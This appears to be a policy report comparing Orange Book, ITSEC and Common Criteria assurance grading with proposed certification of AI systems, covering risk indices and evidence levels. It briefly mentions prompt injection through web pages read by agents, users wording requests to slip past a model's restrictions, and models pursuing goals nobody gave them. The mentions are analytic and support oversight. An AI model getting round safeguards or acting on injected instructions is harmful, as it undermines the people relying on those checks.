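# Graded assurance levels from computer security evaluation as a model for certifying AI systems

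## What assurance levels are, and what the Orange Book and Common Criteria were

An assurance level is a grade for how thoroughly someone has examined a vendor's claims about a product's security or safety. A customer choosing an operating system, a smart card or an AI model can read what protections the vendor advertises but usually cannot tell from outside whether they work. Someone with inside access therefore examines the product and publishes a grade that customers can use instead. The US government began grading commercial computer systems this way in 1983, under a document known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. An international standard, the Common Criteria, later replaced it. People who want outsiders to check AI systems are now interested in both.

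When customers cannot measure quality, bad products drive out good ones, and economists call this a market for lemons. *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2020), argues that security has been such a market for generations. His early example is an 1853 book on locksmithing, which defended printing the secrets of the trade on the grounds that burglars already knew them and only the locksmiths' customers did not. Anderson adds that if buyers go by brand name alone, the vendor may as well buy advertisements as hire security engineers. The biggest technology companies may employ enough specialists to judge a professional security product for themselves, but in his experience even banks, which are large and careful customers, do not.

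### Assurance and functionality

Grading a product's protections requires distinguishing functionality from assurance. Functionality means the protective features a system offers, such as a login screen or a rule about who may open which file. Assurance means justified confidence that the system does what its maker claims.

The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991), part of a report on the poor state of American computer security, explains the difference with picnic tables. Two painted tables look the same and seat the same number of people, but only one is made of pressure-treated lumber. That table will probably last longer, but a buyer can't tell which one it is because of the paint. The buyer can reduce the risk by going to a manufacturer with a reputation to protect. An amateur may build just as good a table, but the buyer has less reason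 to believe it.

That last point also applies to computers. The council gives the hypothetical example of two identical products, one from developers who hold top-secret clearances, work in a guarded building and supply extensive design documents, and the other from developers with no clearances or documentation. Evaluators would probably give the undocumented product a much lower assurance rating, although it is no less secure. They would be right to do so, because they are rating the evidence for each product's security. They rely on such indirect evidence because even an expert cannot examine every part of a computer system as deeply as one would like.

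One AI example is a misuse filter, a classifier that screens users' requests or a model's answers and blocks anything that would help with, say, a cyberattack. The filter is functionality, and assurance is the evidence that it works. That evidence includes how skilled the people who tried to get past the filter were, how long they tried, and whether they attacked the same filter that customers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, points out that an earlier test can easily stop describing the product in use, because a company can relax the filter's threshold, swap in a different classifier or change the routing for some users. It proposes that auditors be able to turn such filters on and off so that they can examine the model and its protection separately.

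Two companies that offer the same filter would therefore look equal on a list of features, even if one supports it with only a reassuring sentence in its release notes and the other provides the results of a month of attacks by outsiders.

A high assurance level also does not imply a high level of safety. As Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor could in principle establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The public seldom sees such results because audits usually let a company fix problems before publication, so people come to assume that a high grade means good safeguards. In 1991, the National Research Council thought that graded products misled inexperienced buyers into believing they could solve complex security problems by choosing a product with the right rating.

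### The Orange Book's seven classes

By the late 1960s several people could use one computer at once, and the US military wanted to keep classified files on machines that people without clearances also used. A Defense Department task force concluded that the technology of the day could not make this safe, and the government funded research for much of the 1970s into operating systems that could. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes how Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, then moved the department away from commissioning secure systems and towards publishing criteria that commercial vendors would build to, with government staff checking the results. A centre at the National Security Agency opened in 1981 to do the checking, and in August 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The Department of Defense (1985) later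 issued a revised version as a standard that all its components had to use.

The Orange Book had to give buyers a yardstick, manufacturers guidance and purchasing officers a standard they could cite in a contract. It sorted products into seven classes. Two terms help explain these classes. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who else may read it. Under mandatory access control, the system attaches labels such as "Secret" to data and enforces them whatever the owner wants.

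- D, minimal protection: the product went through evaluation and failed to meet the requirements of any higher class.
- C1, discretionary security protection: users can keep their files from one another, in a setting where everyone is cooperative and works on equally sensitive data.
- C2, controlled access protection: logins and audit records make each user individually accountable.
- B1, labeled security protection: the system labels data by sensitivity and enforces mandatory access control.
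- B2, structured protection: mandatory control extends to everything in the system, the developer supplies a formal model of the security policy, and the design deals with covert channels, the indirect routes by which one program can leak information to another.
- B3, security domains: the part of the system that enforces security checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough for people to analyse and test.
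- A1, verified design: the features are those of B3, but the developer also specifies the design formally and uses mathematical methods to verify it.

(A separate guide told agencies which class they needed for which data and users.)

Each Orange Book rating set requirements for both features and assurance. A vendor who wanted a B2 rating had to supply both the B2 features and the B2 evidence. Only the last step, from B3 to A1, required more evidence without requiring more features.

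Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's architects, says in the memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that a colleague, Dan Edwards, modelled the labels on bond ratings. The drafters feared that somebody would later add a weaker class at the bottom of a division, so they numbered the lowest class 1 to leave no room beneath it.

Bundling requirements into classes has several advantages. Evaluators get faster as they see more products aiming at the same class. Vendors have only a few targets and can spread the cost of meeting one over many customers. Buyers who don't know which features belong together get a sensible combination chosen for them. The National Research Council acknowledged these advantages but opposed such tight bundling, mainly because products got no credit for strengths that the classes didn't mention. For example, the Orange Book dealt mostly with keeping data secret,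 so a system got no credit for preventing unauthorised changes to data, which was what many businesses cared about.

Because the criteria bundled features with assurance, a product with excellent evidence behind it could also get a low rating. KVM/370 was an IBM virtual machine system rebuilt around a small secure core, and the first public draft of the criteria had named it as a candidate for A1. Schaefer recalls that it met the requirements for architecture and formal verification. But its core could not distinguish the actions of individual users who shared a virtual machine, so it lacked a feature required from the C classes upwards. Under the rules it would have been rated D, with no indication of how carefully it had been designed.

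Something similar but milder happened with IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes. The draft had cited it as an example of C2, but in 1984 it received a C1, the only one ever awarded. The two memoirs disagree about why. Lipner remembers talk that RACF did not guarantee that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones, while Schaefer blames an option to switch off auditing. In both accounts, IBM was protecting the performance of its customers' systems, and a single shortcoming determined the grade.

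### ITSEC and the Common Criteria

European governments separated the security features and assurance that the Orange Book had combined in a single rating. They had commercial reasons to write their own criteria, because the American centre did not evaluate foreign vendors' products. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom merged their national criteria into the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, or ITSEC, and the British Department of Trade and Industry (1991) published version 1.2 for a provisional period of two years.

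ITSEC gave a product two marks instead of one, the first for its features and the second for the evidence that it implemented them correctly. In the draft that the National Research Council reviewed, the feature marks ran from F1 to F10 and the evidence marks from E0 to E6. F1 to F5 followed the features of the Orange Book classes from C1 to B3, and F6 to F10 covered matters that the Americans had left out, such as the availability of a system and the security of networks. Each Orange Book class still corresponded roughly to a pair of marks. C2 corresponded to F2 with E2, B3 to F5 with E5, and A1 to F5 with E6. ITSEC also allowed all the other pairings, so a vendor whose product had modest features and very strong evidence could now state that with a pair such as F2 and E6.

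The council called ITSEC a reasonable example of how far to unbundle, but cautioned that free choice allows silly combinations, such as elaborate access controls with no audit trail, and that too many possible ratings can confuse people. Schaefer still thinks the seven all-or-nothing classes were right. In his view, letting everyone write their own requirements produces a huge number of slightly different products that even sophisticated customers will struggle to compare. He has a point about comparison, but KVM/370 is a difficult case for his view, because a single-letter rating would have been easy to compare and would have misled the buyer.

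Vendors who sold on both sides of the Atlantic now had to go through two evaluations, which was expensive. Talks about a common scheme began in the early 1990s. The *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* record a plan for an editorial board with members from the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom to align the Orange Book and its draft American successor with ITSEC and a set of Canadian criteria. Most of the drafting took place in 1994 and 1995, according to Anderson, and the European approach prevailed. The agreement that replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC followed in 1999.

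The rest of this report uses four terms from the Common Criteria. Suppose a company wants a certificate for a smart card.

- The target of evaluation is the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory examines. Whatever lies outside it, the certificate does not cover.
- A Protection Profile is a reusable set of requirements for a type of product, here smart cards in general. Users, governments or technical communities can write one.
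- The Security Target is the document, usually from the vendor, that states what this particular card claims to do. The laboratory evaluates the card against it.
- The Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL, is one of seven predefined packages of evidence, from EAL1, which asks for little more than functional testing, to EAL7, which asks for a formally verified design.

Features and assurance are now completely separate. An EAL4 certificate for a smart card and one for a firewall mean that the laboratories examined the two products to about the same depth. A customer has to read the Security Target to find out what each product protects against. Vendors have some freedom to choose what the target covers, and Anderson complains of vendors who submit the code that starts up a device and leave out most of the operating system.

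Most products stay in the lower half of the scale. EAL4 is the highest level that ordinary commercial products commonly reach. Of the 1,472 products with certificates in 2020, Anderson counts 85 at EAL6 or above. The United States has since moved away from the levels towards fixed requirements for each type of product.

### How the Orange Book turned out

The Orange Book expected vendors to enter at C2, add labels to reach B1 and then start what it regarded as the real work at B2. Staff at the centre called B1 "training wheels". But by Lipner's count, only 15 of the 76 evaluations the centre completed between 1984 and 1998 were at B2 or above: six at B2, five at B3 and four at A1. Of the rest, 32 were at C2, 28 at B1 and one, for RACF, at C1.

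These figures make the scheme look somewhat more successful than it was, because they count successive versions of the same product separately and include a few databases and network components. There were 17 evaluations in 1994, 11 in 1995 and no more than six in any other year. Two general-purpose operating systems, Honeywell's Multics and its small secure processor SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher by 1990, and new projects at that level had almost stopped. That year, Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor because it saw too few buyers. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and then gave it to a consulting firm.

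A purchasing rule did work. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92", so most big vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation. Government demand could evidently get vendors to make small changes to the products they already sold, but not to build something their other customers did not want.

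Lipner concludes that "the negatives appear to outweigh the positives". The government market was too small to change how vendors built products, and neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes the Orange Book required. Researchers and vendors spent years on mandatory controls, formal models of those controls, excessive documentation and features that customers never used.

Lipner also sees some benefits in the scheme. The controls that C2 required, such as individual logins and audit records, are common in ordinary products today, though he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. The scheme made vendors pay attention to security. It also led governments to cooperate some twenty years later. When Lipner wrote, 17 countries carried out Common Criteria evaluations and another nine accepted the results. He thinks this cooperation might yet tip the balance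 in the scheme's favor.

Lipner is not a neutral observer, since he reviewed the Orange Book's drafts while working for Digital Equipment, which later cancelled its high-security product. But Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book and remains proud of much of it, agrees with him on the central fact, having found a generation later that essentially no commercial system in use offered the protection of a B2 Multics. They disagree about the cause. Schaefer blames the evaluations themselves, which were so slow and unpredictable in cost that vendors gave up.

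The disagreement matters for AI because a scheme that grades only the evidence might avoid the problem if the classes failed by demanding features nobody wanted, but not if slow evaluation killed the market. The counts alone aren't enough to show which account is right, and both are probably partly right. Vendors could get through the process, since they finished dozens of evaluations at C2, where the required features were close to what they already sold. The process was hardest at the top of the scale, where the evaluators had the most to check.

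The number of government-endorsed security evaluations per year rose sharply after the switch to the Common Criteria, according to Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations*, for which Rick Smith tracked down every evaluation report he could find. Smith regards the certificates as a form of due diligence, not a guarantee of safety. Anderson credits the standard with "some limited success", mainly in specialised markets such as smart cards and electronic signature devices, where regulations or industry rules create a need for a certificate.

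### Why the record matters for AI

AI has reached a similar point. Some governments and companies already accept that outsiders should examine powerful models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. But the field has no agreed way to describe how deep such an examination went.

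Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside evaluations of AI models as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public. A few had more, under confidential contracts drawn up case by case. The documents that companies publish with a new model often left out the evaluators' methods, and sometimes their names. Readers told that a third party had assessed a model therefore often couldn't tell whether it had run a few tests through the public interface or studied internal documents at length. A buyer who relies on an inspection because they can't judge the product may be unable to judge the inspection either. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which would state how far an auditor had to take the company's word.

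Others are drawing on the older security regimes too. RAND has sketched several compliance schemes for AI security, including a government programme that would authorise developers for federal use and an industry consortium that would certify firms. In the US, the part of government that produced the Orange Book is again involved. The US AI Action Plan, as Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) summarises it, directs defence, intelligence and standards agencies to refine the military's rules for responsible AI and to publish a new standard on AI assurance for the intelligence community.

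Anyone who certifies AI systems this way would be copying a method with a mixed record. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study published by Microsoft, Baker reviews sixty years of attempts to secure computers by setting standards and testing against them. He calls this approach the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found, but "at best a partial success". He attributes much of the failure to politics and policy, and suspects that AI standards will succeed and fail in much the same ways.

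## How a required level is matched to the risk

An Orange Book class described a product, but a buyer still had to decide which class was good enough for a particular job. A machine whose users may all see everything on it needs less protection than one that military planners share with people who have no clearance. In June 1985 the DoD Computer Security Center, which had published the Orange Book, issued a rule for making this decision in *Computer Security Requirements*. An official rates the most sensitive data on the system, subtracts a rating for the least trusted user, and looks up the lowest acceptable class for the difference.

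### The risk index

Rmin is the clearance of the least-cleared user, on a scale from 0 to 7. Rmax is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data, also from 0 to 7. Some data also belongs to a category, an extra restriction such as a ban on showing it to foreigners, and people need separate authorisation for each category. Slightly simplified, the scales are:

| Rating | Least-cleared user (Rmin) | Most sensitive data (Rmax) |
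|---|---|---|
| 0 | No clearance | Unclassified |
| 1 | No clearance, but may see sensitive unclassified data | Sensitive but unclassified |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential |
| 3 | Secret | Secret |
| 4 | Top Secret, after an ordinary background investigation | Secret, in one category |
| 5 | Top Secret, after a special background investigation | Top Secret, or Secret in several categories |
| 6 | Authorised for one category | Top Secret, in one category |
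| 7 | Authorised for several categories | Top Secret, in several categories |

Secret data has a rating of 3 and Top Secret data a rating of 5 because losing Secret data would do "serious" damage to national security, while losing Top Secret data would do "exceptionally grave" damage.

The risk index is the data's rating (Rmax) minus the user's rating (Rmin). If the user's rating equals or exceeds the data's, the index is 0, or 1 if the system holds a category that some users may not see. The centre corrected the formula's result in one case. A user with an ordinary Top Secret clearance (4) may see Top Secret data (5), but the formula would give an index of 1, so the centre set it to 0.

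The required class also depends on who wrote the applications that run on the system. In a closed environment, the developers hold suitable clearances (at least Secret, if the data is Secret or higher) and strict control over changes keeps malicious code out. If either condition fails, the environment is open. *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (Neugent and Olson, 1985), the companion volume that explains the rule, states that most systems were in open environments.

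| Risk index | Minimum class, open environment | Minimum class, closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2 | C2 |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 to 7 | * | * |

(At index 0, C1 is enough if nothing on the system is sensitive, and there is no minimum if every user also needs all the data for their work.)

Three cases show how it works.

- Every user has at least a Secret clearance and the system holds Top Secret data. The index is 5 − 3 = 2, so the agency needs a B2 system in either environment.
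- Some users have no clearance and the system holds Secret data. The index is 3 − 0 = 3, so the agency needs B3 in an open environment and B2 in a closed one.
- Some users have no clearance and the system holds Top Secret data. The index is 5 − 0 = 5, and where the class should be there is an asterisk.

The closed column is more lenient because the main danger there is an honest programming mistake that somebody later exploits. Neugent and Olson argue that the careful structure of a B2 system removes much of that danger, so B2 can cover a wider gap between users' clearances and the sensitivity of the data.

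In the rule, "user" includes anyone who receives output from the system or supplies input to it, unless a responsible person reliably reviews that material. Neugent and Olson give the example of a system with Secret data and some users who have only Confidential clearances. The index is 1, so a B1 system is enough. If somebody then sends a report from the system that looks unclassified to a person with no clearance, and nobody checks it first, that person becomes an indirect user. The index rises to 3, and B1 is no longer enough.

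The rule contains no probabilities. Neugent and Olson justify each step by describing the classes. B1 is the lowest class with mandatory access control, B2 is "relatively resistant to penetration", and B3 is "highly resistant". The two cite no measurements showing that B2 is enough for an index of 2. The subtraction also treats very different situations as equal. The index is 3 for an uncleared stranger on a system with Secret data, and also for an officer with a Secret clearance on a system with Top Secret data in one category. Both systems need B3, although only the officer has passed an official check.

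Neugent and Olson knew that other things affect risk, including the severity of the threat and how much a mission depends on the system. They left these out because officials could apply the risk index uniformly. The classes in the table are minimums. A large number of users with low clearances, or a large volume of the most sensitive data, might justify a higher class.

### When no class is high enough

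The asterisk means that protecting such a system by computer alone is "beyond the state of current computer security technology". An agency with an index of 5 or more had to add guards, personnel checks or administrative procedures. It could also process sensitive data in separate periods, clearing the machine before anyone else used it.

The asterisk is probably the most valuable entry in the table. A1 was the Orange Book's highest class, and the book's own publishers were warning customers that it was not good enough for uncleared users and Top Secret data in an open environment. Buyers easily assume that the top grade on any scale is good enough for anything, but a vendor with an A1 certificate could not honestly claim that. The asterisk also directed agencies towards measures outside the computer, when they might otherwise have spent years looking for a better computer.

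It was still a judgement, and the centre's own documents differed on it. In the closed table of *Computer Security Requirements*, the asterisks begin at 5. Neugent and Olson's closed table, of the same date, has A1 at 5 and begins the asterisks at 6, and they cite uncleared users with Top Secret data as a case that a closed environment makes supportable. An agency in that position could have found its system permitted under Neugent and Olson's table but not under the other.

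Another possible response to a risk that the top grade can't cover is to add a higher grade. George Jelen, who had helped formulate the 1985 rule, later proposed an eighth class, above A1, in *A Stab at A2 Criteria*, but mainly to deal with unauthorised changes to data and with subversion. A higher grade helps only if someone knows how to build and examine a product that qualifies for it.

### The Navy's objection

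Carl Landwehr of the Naval Research Laboratory and H. O. Lubbes of the command that bought the Navy's electronics thought the rule was too simple while it was still a draft. Their paper, *Determining Security Requirements for Complex Systems with the Orange Book*, called the scheme "inadequate" for many complex systems because it took no account of what users could do. The rule treated someone who watches a screen of stock prices the same as someone who can write programs on the computer behind it, although the first person has far fewer ways to attack that computer.

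They kept the subtraction, which they called data exposure, and added three factors, each with a rating from 1 to 3:

- Local processing: 1 for a terminal that only receives, 2 for an interactive terminal with fixed functions, 3 for a personal computer or anything else the user can program.
- Communication path: 1 for a one-way relay of messages, 2 for a two-way relay, 3 for a live connection.
- User capability: 1 for output only, 2 for a fixed set of transactions, 3 for full programming.

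With one small exception, the "system risk" is the sum of the ratings and ranges from 3 to 9. A second table combines system risk with data exposure to give an Orange Book class.

The main example is a system that tracks ships and holds Top Secret data in several categories, rated 7. Its analysts may see all of it, so their data exposure is 0. They enter transactions from fixed-function terminals with a direct connection, which gives a system risk of 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, and the table requires C2. Some of the subscribers who receive the system's reports have only Secret clearances, rated 3, so their data exposure is 4. They have receive-only terminals on a one-way link and can't enter anything, so their system risk is the minimum, 3, but the table still requires B2. The whole system has to meet the stricter requirement, B2.

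Under the Defense Department's rule, the same system would have an index of 4 and need A1 in an open environment. Landwehr and Lubbes accepted that their method was sometimes more lenient, but replied that the department had to assume the worst about every user because its rule could not distinguish users who only read data from users who could program. The two methods nearly agreed when users could program. For an Air Force system with Top Secret data and some Secret-cleared programmers, the department's rule gives B2, and their method gives a result on the border between B1 and B2.

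Their method also responds to changes that the official rule does not account for. If the subscribers are given personal computers, for example, the system risk rises from 3 to 5 and the requirement from B2 to B3, even though the data and the clearances stay the same. If they also get a live connection and can enter transactions, the requirement becomes A1. A sponsor can then work out the full cost of the new terminals. If the only available computer is rated B1, the sponsor can look for functions to remove so that B1 is enough.

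The asterisk's position also changes. Landwehr and Lubbes left cells blank where they thought adequate security was technically infeasible. At a data exposure of 5, the cells are blank for users with a system risk of 6 or more, but A1 or even a borderline B3 is enough for users who can only read.

Landwehr and Lubbes (1985) applied the method to real systems in *An Approach to Determining Computer Security Requirements for Navy Systems* and recommended that the Navy adopt it. They admitted that nobody can quantify risk precisely, but thought coarse numbers were better than ignoring the factors. They filled in their final table by working through examples and consulting existing guidance, so its entries, like those in the department's table, rest on expert intuition.

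The critics were right about what the rule left out, but the centre, which thanked Lubbes for reviewing the final version, kept the original inputs: clearance, data and development environment. With those simple inputs, two officials who looked at the same system would usually reach the same answer, and a sponsor could not get the requirement lowered by describing the terminals favourably.

### "C2 by '92"

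Matching a class to the risk only matters if someone has to buy a system of that class. In July 1987 the NTISSC, a government committee on information security, set a minimum for the whole executive branch and its contractors. Its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, the policy behind the slogan "C2 by '92", covered every computer system whose users did not all have the same authorisation to see its sensitive data. Dixie Baker's *Assessing Controlled Access Protection* quotes the policy as requiring all such systems to provide controlled access protection, which defines class C2, within five years.

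Under the risk index, a system with an index of 0, where every user was cleared for all the data, required C2. The 1987 policy set the same minimum for systems with much wider gaps between users' clearances and the data's classification. An agency with Secret-cleared users and Top Secret data needed B2 under the index but could satisfy the national policy with C2.

The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)* (1988) still formally matched levels to risk. It made the risk index its standard procedure and kept the asterisk, but dropped the closed column, so every system now faced the stricter open requirements. Only the lowest requirement, C2, had a common deadline. Systems that needed it had to have its features by 1992. For systems that needed more, each office would draw up its own timetable and submit it to the official who approved the system.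 Where new security features would be too expensive or disruptive, officials could accept other safeguards or grant an exception.

Vendors responded to the requirement that had a deadline, and Lipner notes that government customers then found it hard to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 evaluation. Agencies therefore complied more or less by default. The National Academies observed around 1990 that more products were reaching the higher B1 level, often because vendors had adapted existing ones.

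The policy probably did not cause the collapse at B2 and above. Demand was already weak, and Lipner says only that the change of emphasis "coincided" with the collapse. He suspects that the centre's leaders had partly lost faith in mandatory controls after an experiment with a military message system showed that a system built on them was almost unusable. Still, the flat minimum removed one of the few remaining reasons to aim higher, because a vendor with a C2 rating could now sell to most of the government, and agencies had no deadline for buying the B3 systems that vendors spent years on.

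Setting the same requirement for everyone can also set it too high for some. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this case in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*. British guidance once told small firms, some of them struggling to pay their monthly bills, to build defences that could resist a hostile state. They couldn't afford it, and Martin says it was never going to happen. He wants higher standards for critical services and lighter ones for small businesses, and he warns that impossibly high entry requirements keep out new suppliers.

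Martin is right that one standard cannot suit everyone, but he combines two reasons for varying it. A corner shop faces less risk than a power grid, and it also has less money. The 1985 rule was based only on risk. That seems the better choice for AI, because a small company could release a model that is dangerous to everyone else. If the company can't afford the evidence such a model requires, that is a reason to restrict the model or subsidise the examination.

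### What an AI version would subtract

For AI, the natural counterpart to sensitive data is a dangerous capability, and the counterpart to a clearance is how carefully users have been vetted. The gap between the danger of the capability and the level of vetting would determine how much evidence a developer must supply that its safeguards work. Existing schemes are mostly based on one side of this comparison. Company capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, the EU AI Act's high-risk categories depend largely on what a system is for, and the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues apply to the developer.

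The following scales for models that are good at hacking are invented for illustration. No company or regulator uses them. The index is hazard minus vetting, with a minimum of 0.

| Number | Hazard of the capability | Vetting of the least-vetted user | Evidence required at this index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds little to a search engine | Anonymous | Developer's description of its safeguards |
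| 1 | Helps beginners use known attacks | Confirmed identity | Developer's own test results |
| 2 | Makes skilled attackers much faster | Confirmed job in security | Outside tests through the customer interface |
| 3 | Finds and exploits new flaws unaided | Named staff of an approved organisation, with logged use | Months of outside attacks, with inside access |
| 4 | Breaks into well-defended networks unaided | Government-cleared staff on an isolated network | * |

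A model with hazard 3 that anyone can use anonymously has an index of 3, so outside testers would have to spend months attacking its safeguards. If only people with confirmed security jobs can use it, the index is 1. A model with hazard 4 and anonymous users gets the asterisk, which means no known evidence about its safeguards is good enough and the developer has to restrict access or withhold the model.

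The restricted-access programmes that AI companies ran in 2026 for cyber-capable models follow similar reasoning, giving vetted defenders abilities that the general public does not get. In the table, limiting a hazard-4 model to named staff of approved organisations moves it from the asterisk to an index of 1, without changing the model or its filters. Agencies in the 1980s had the same option. Landwehr and Lubbes point out that under the draft rule, agencies could lower the requirement only by limiting the data or raising the clearances.

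A Pentagon clearance had a fairly standard meaning. Neugent and Olson describe a special background investigation that typically went back 15 years and included inquiries in the person's former neighbourhoods. AI companies choose their own criteria for approving users, and approving an organisation is a much weaker check than investigating each employee who will use the model.

Like the original, the illustration can give the same index to systems that could do very different amounts of damage. A hazard-4 model with vetting of 3 gets an index of 1, and so does a hazard-1 model open to anonymous users. Both would need only the developer's own test results, which seems clearly wrong because a single stolen account would do far more damage in the first case. A better version would set a minimum amount of evidence for each hazard level, however good the vetting.

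AI certification should use the same broad definition of a user. If an approved company builds the model into a product, the product's customers are indirect users, and the vetting rating should reflect how well they have been vetted. An AI agent that reads web pages takes input from whoever wrote them, and attackers can hide instructions there. Unless someone reliably reviews that input, anyone with a website should be counted among the least-vetted users.

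### Where the subtraction fails

The formula treats people as the source of harm, so the index is low when every user is trustworthy. But an autonomous system can misunderstand its task or pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and vetting its users does not reduce either risk.

The 1985 rule partly addressed this problem. In an open environment, officials assumed that applications might contain malicious code, regardless of who used the system. They could drop that assumption if cleared developers had written the code and controlled every change. Neugent and Olson explain that the rule relied on clearances because there were few other ways to assess how application software would behave. This reasoning does not apply to AI, because trustworthy developers can train a model that behaves in ways none of them intended. Vetting the developers is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave.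 An AI scheme would need a separate rating for what the system might do on its own, which vetting the developers could not lower. It should then apply whichever requirement is stricter, as Landwehr and Lubbes did for their two groups of users.

The hazard rating is also less stable than a classification. A Secret document stays Secret until an official changes the marking, whereas a model's rating depends on what testers managed to get the model to do. Later users may find better prompts, connect the model to new tools or let it work for longer, and a model rated 2 at release may turn out to deserve a 3. The 1988 directive required officials to reapprove each system at least every three years, and sooner if a change affected its security, but an AI model's rating can become wrong even if the developer changes nothing. If the developer has published the model's weights, it also can't respond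 by restricting access to vetted users, because anyone can keep using the model.

The hardest problem is that general-purpose models have no fixed use. In the 1980s, evaluators graded a product, and then an agency calculated the index for one installation, where it knew the users and the data. But if a company that offers a single model to millions of people bases the index on the most dangerous thing the model can do and the least-vetted person who can access it, the index will be high for everyone, including a student who wants help with an essay.

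Rating each deployment separately would be fairer. A hospital might use a model only to schedule appointments, with no access to anything else, and Landwehr and Lubbes would have given such a system a lower risk rating because it limits what its users can do. Critics objected that nobody had rigorously distinguished systems that users can program from those that only accept set transactions. Landwehr and Lubbes replied that the distinction was easy enough in practice, and that doubtful cases should get the higher risk rating. With a language model almost every case is doubtful, because users can type anything into a box meant for appointments, and some will find wording that gets the model to do something else. The hospital would need evidence that its restrictions hold before it could claim the lower rating.

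## What evidence each level demands, and how much of it AI developers can supply

The Common Criteria give a long and unusually exact list of what counts as evidence. The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), breaks evidence down into small numbered requirements, such as a record of the developer's tests, and each Evaluation Assurance Level is a fixed selection of them. A vendor can add requirements to a level but can't leave any out, so a product can't be certified at EAL4 unless the vendor provides its source code.

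### From EAL1 to EAL7

| Level | Official description | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The evaluator tests the product as customers get it, checks the manual and searches public sources for known flaws |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer supplies a basic design, its own test results, and evidence of version control and secure delivery |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Tests cover more of the product, and the developer shows how it prevents tampering during development |
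| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The developer supplies the source code of the security functions, a modular design and a complete description of the interfaces |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | The design is in a semiformal notation and the code has a clear structure |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | The developer adds a formal model of selected security policies, keeps the design simple and layered, and maps it completely to the code |
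| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The developer adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design, and the evaluator confirms all the developer's test results |

(A semiformal notation has a restricted vocabulary with defined meanings, like a state diagram. A formal one is mathematical, so people can prove things about it.)

An evaluator can complete EAL1 cheaply and without the developer's help. Most of the AI evaluators in the survey by Brundage and colleagues worked under roughly these conditions. From EAL2 upwards, the developer has to give the evaluator access to internal documents.

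EAL1 has 13 requirements, EAL4 has 24 and EAL7 has 26. A vendor at EAL4 therefore already supplies almost every kind of evidence, and the higher levels mostly require the same kinds in a more rigorous form, at much greater cost. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level a vendor is likely to reach economically with an existing product line. Above that, the vendor usually has to design the product for certification from the start. An AI company that trains a model before thinking about certification is in the same position as a vendor with an existing product.

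The Orange Book's A1, which required a formally verified design, belongs near the top of this scale. A1 accepted an informal demonstration that the code matched the specification, and EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the code either. Even at the highest grades, people have to check that the programmers implemented the verified design.

### Why the top levels need a small core

EAL7 is practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality", according to the standard. This is because a proof requires a precisely stated claim. Designers can write a complete rule, such as "no program may copy data from a Secret file to an unclassified one", and put all the code that enforces it into one small core, as the Orange Book required from level B3 upward. Evaluators can then concentrate on the core, even if the rest of the system runs to millions of lines and contains many mistakes.

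A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody has found a small core among them that enforces a rule regardless of what the rest do. People also have no complete definition of the behaviour they want from a model, such as refusing to help with weapons or being honest with its users.

The software around the model is more promising. An AI agent often runs in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. An engineer can precisely state a rule such as "Nothing inside may open a connection to the internet", and a developer could build the part that enforces it to EAL6 or even EAL7. The certificate would cover only the sandbox, but it would still be worth having, given what happened at OpenAI in 2026 (described below).

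### How evaluators score an attack

The levels also differ in how strong an attacker the product has to withstand. The evaluation methodology that accompanies the standard, Common Criteria (2022), measures this in points. When evaluators find an attack that works, they add up what it would cost an attacker:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a fortnight 2, up to a month 4, up to two months 7, up to three 10, up to four 13, up to five 15, up to six 17, longer 19 |
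| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement) 3, sensitive (known to certain teams) 7, critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy (less than a day's access) 1, moderate (less than a month) 4, difficult (a month or more) 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
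| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

(Opportunity also depends on how many copies of the product the attacker needs, which matters for smart cards that break under attack.)

The total falls into one of five bands, and each level tolerates only attacks above a certain cost:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels that a product can still pass |
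|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-basic | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | EAL1 to EAL4 |
| 20 to 24 | High | EAL1 to EAL5 |
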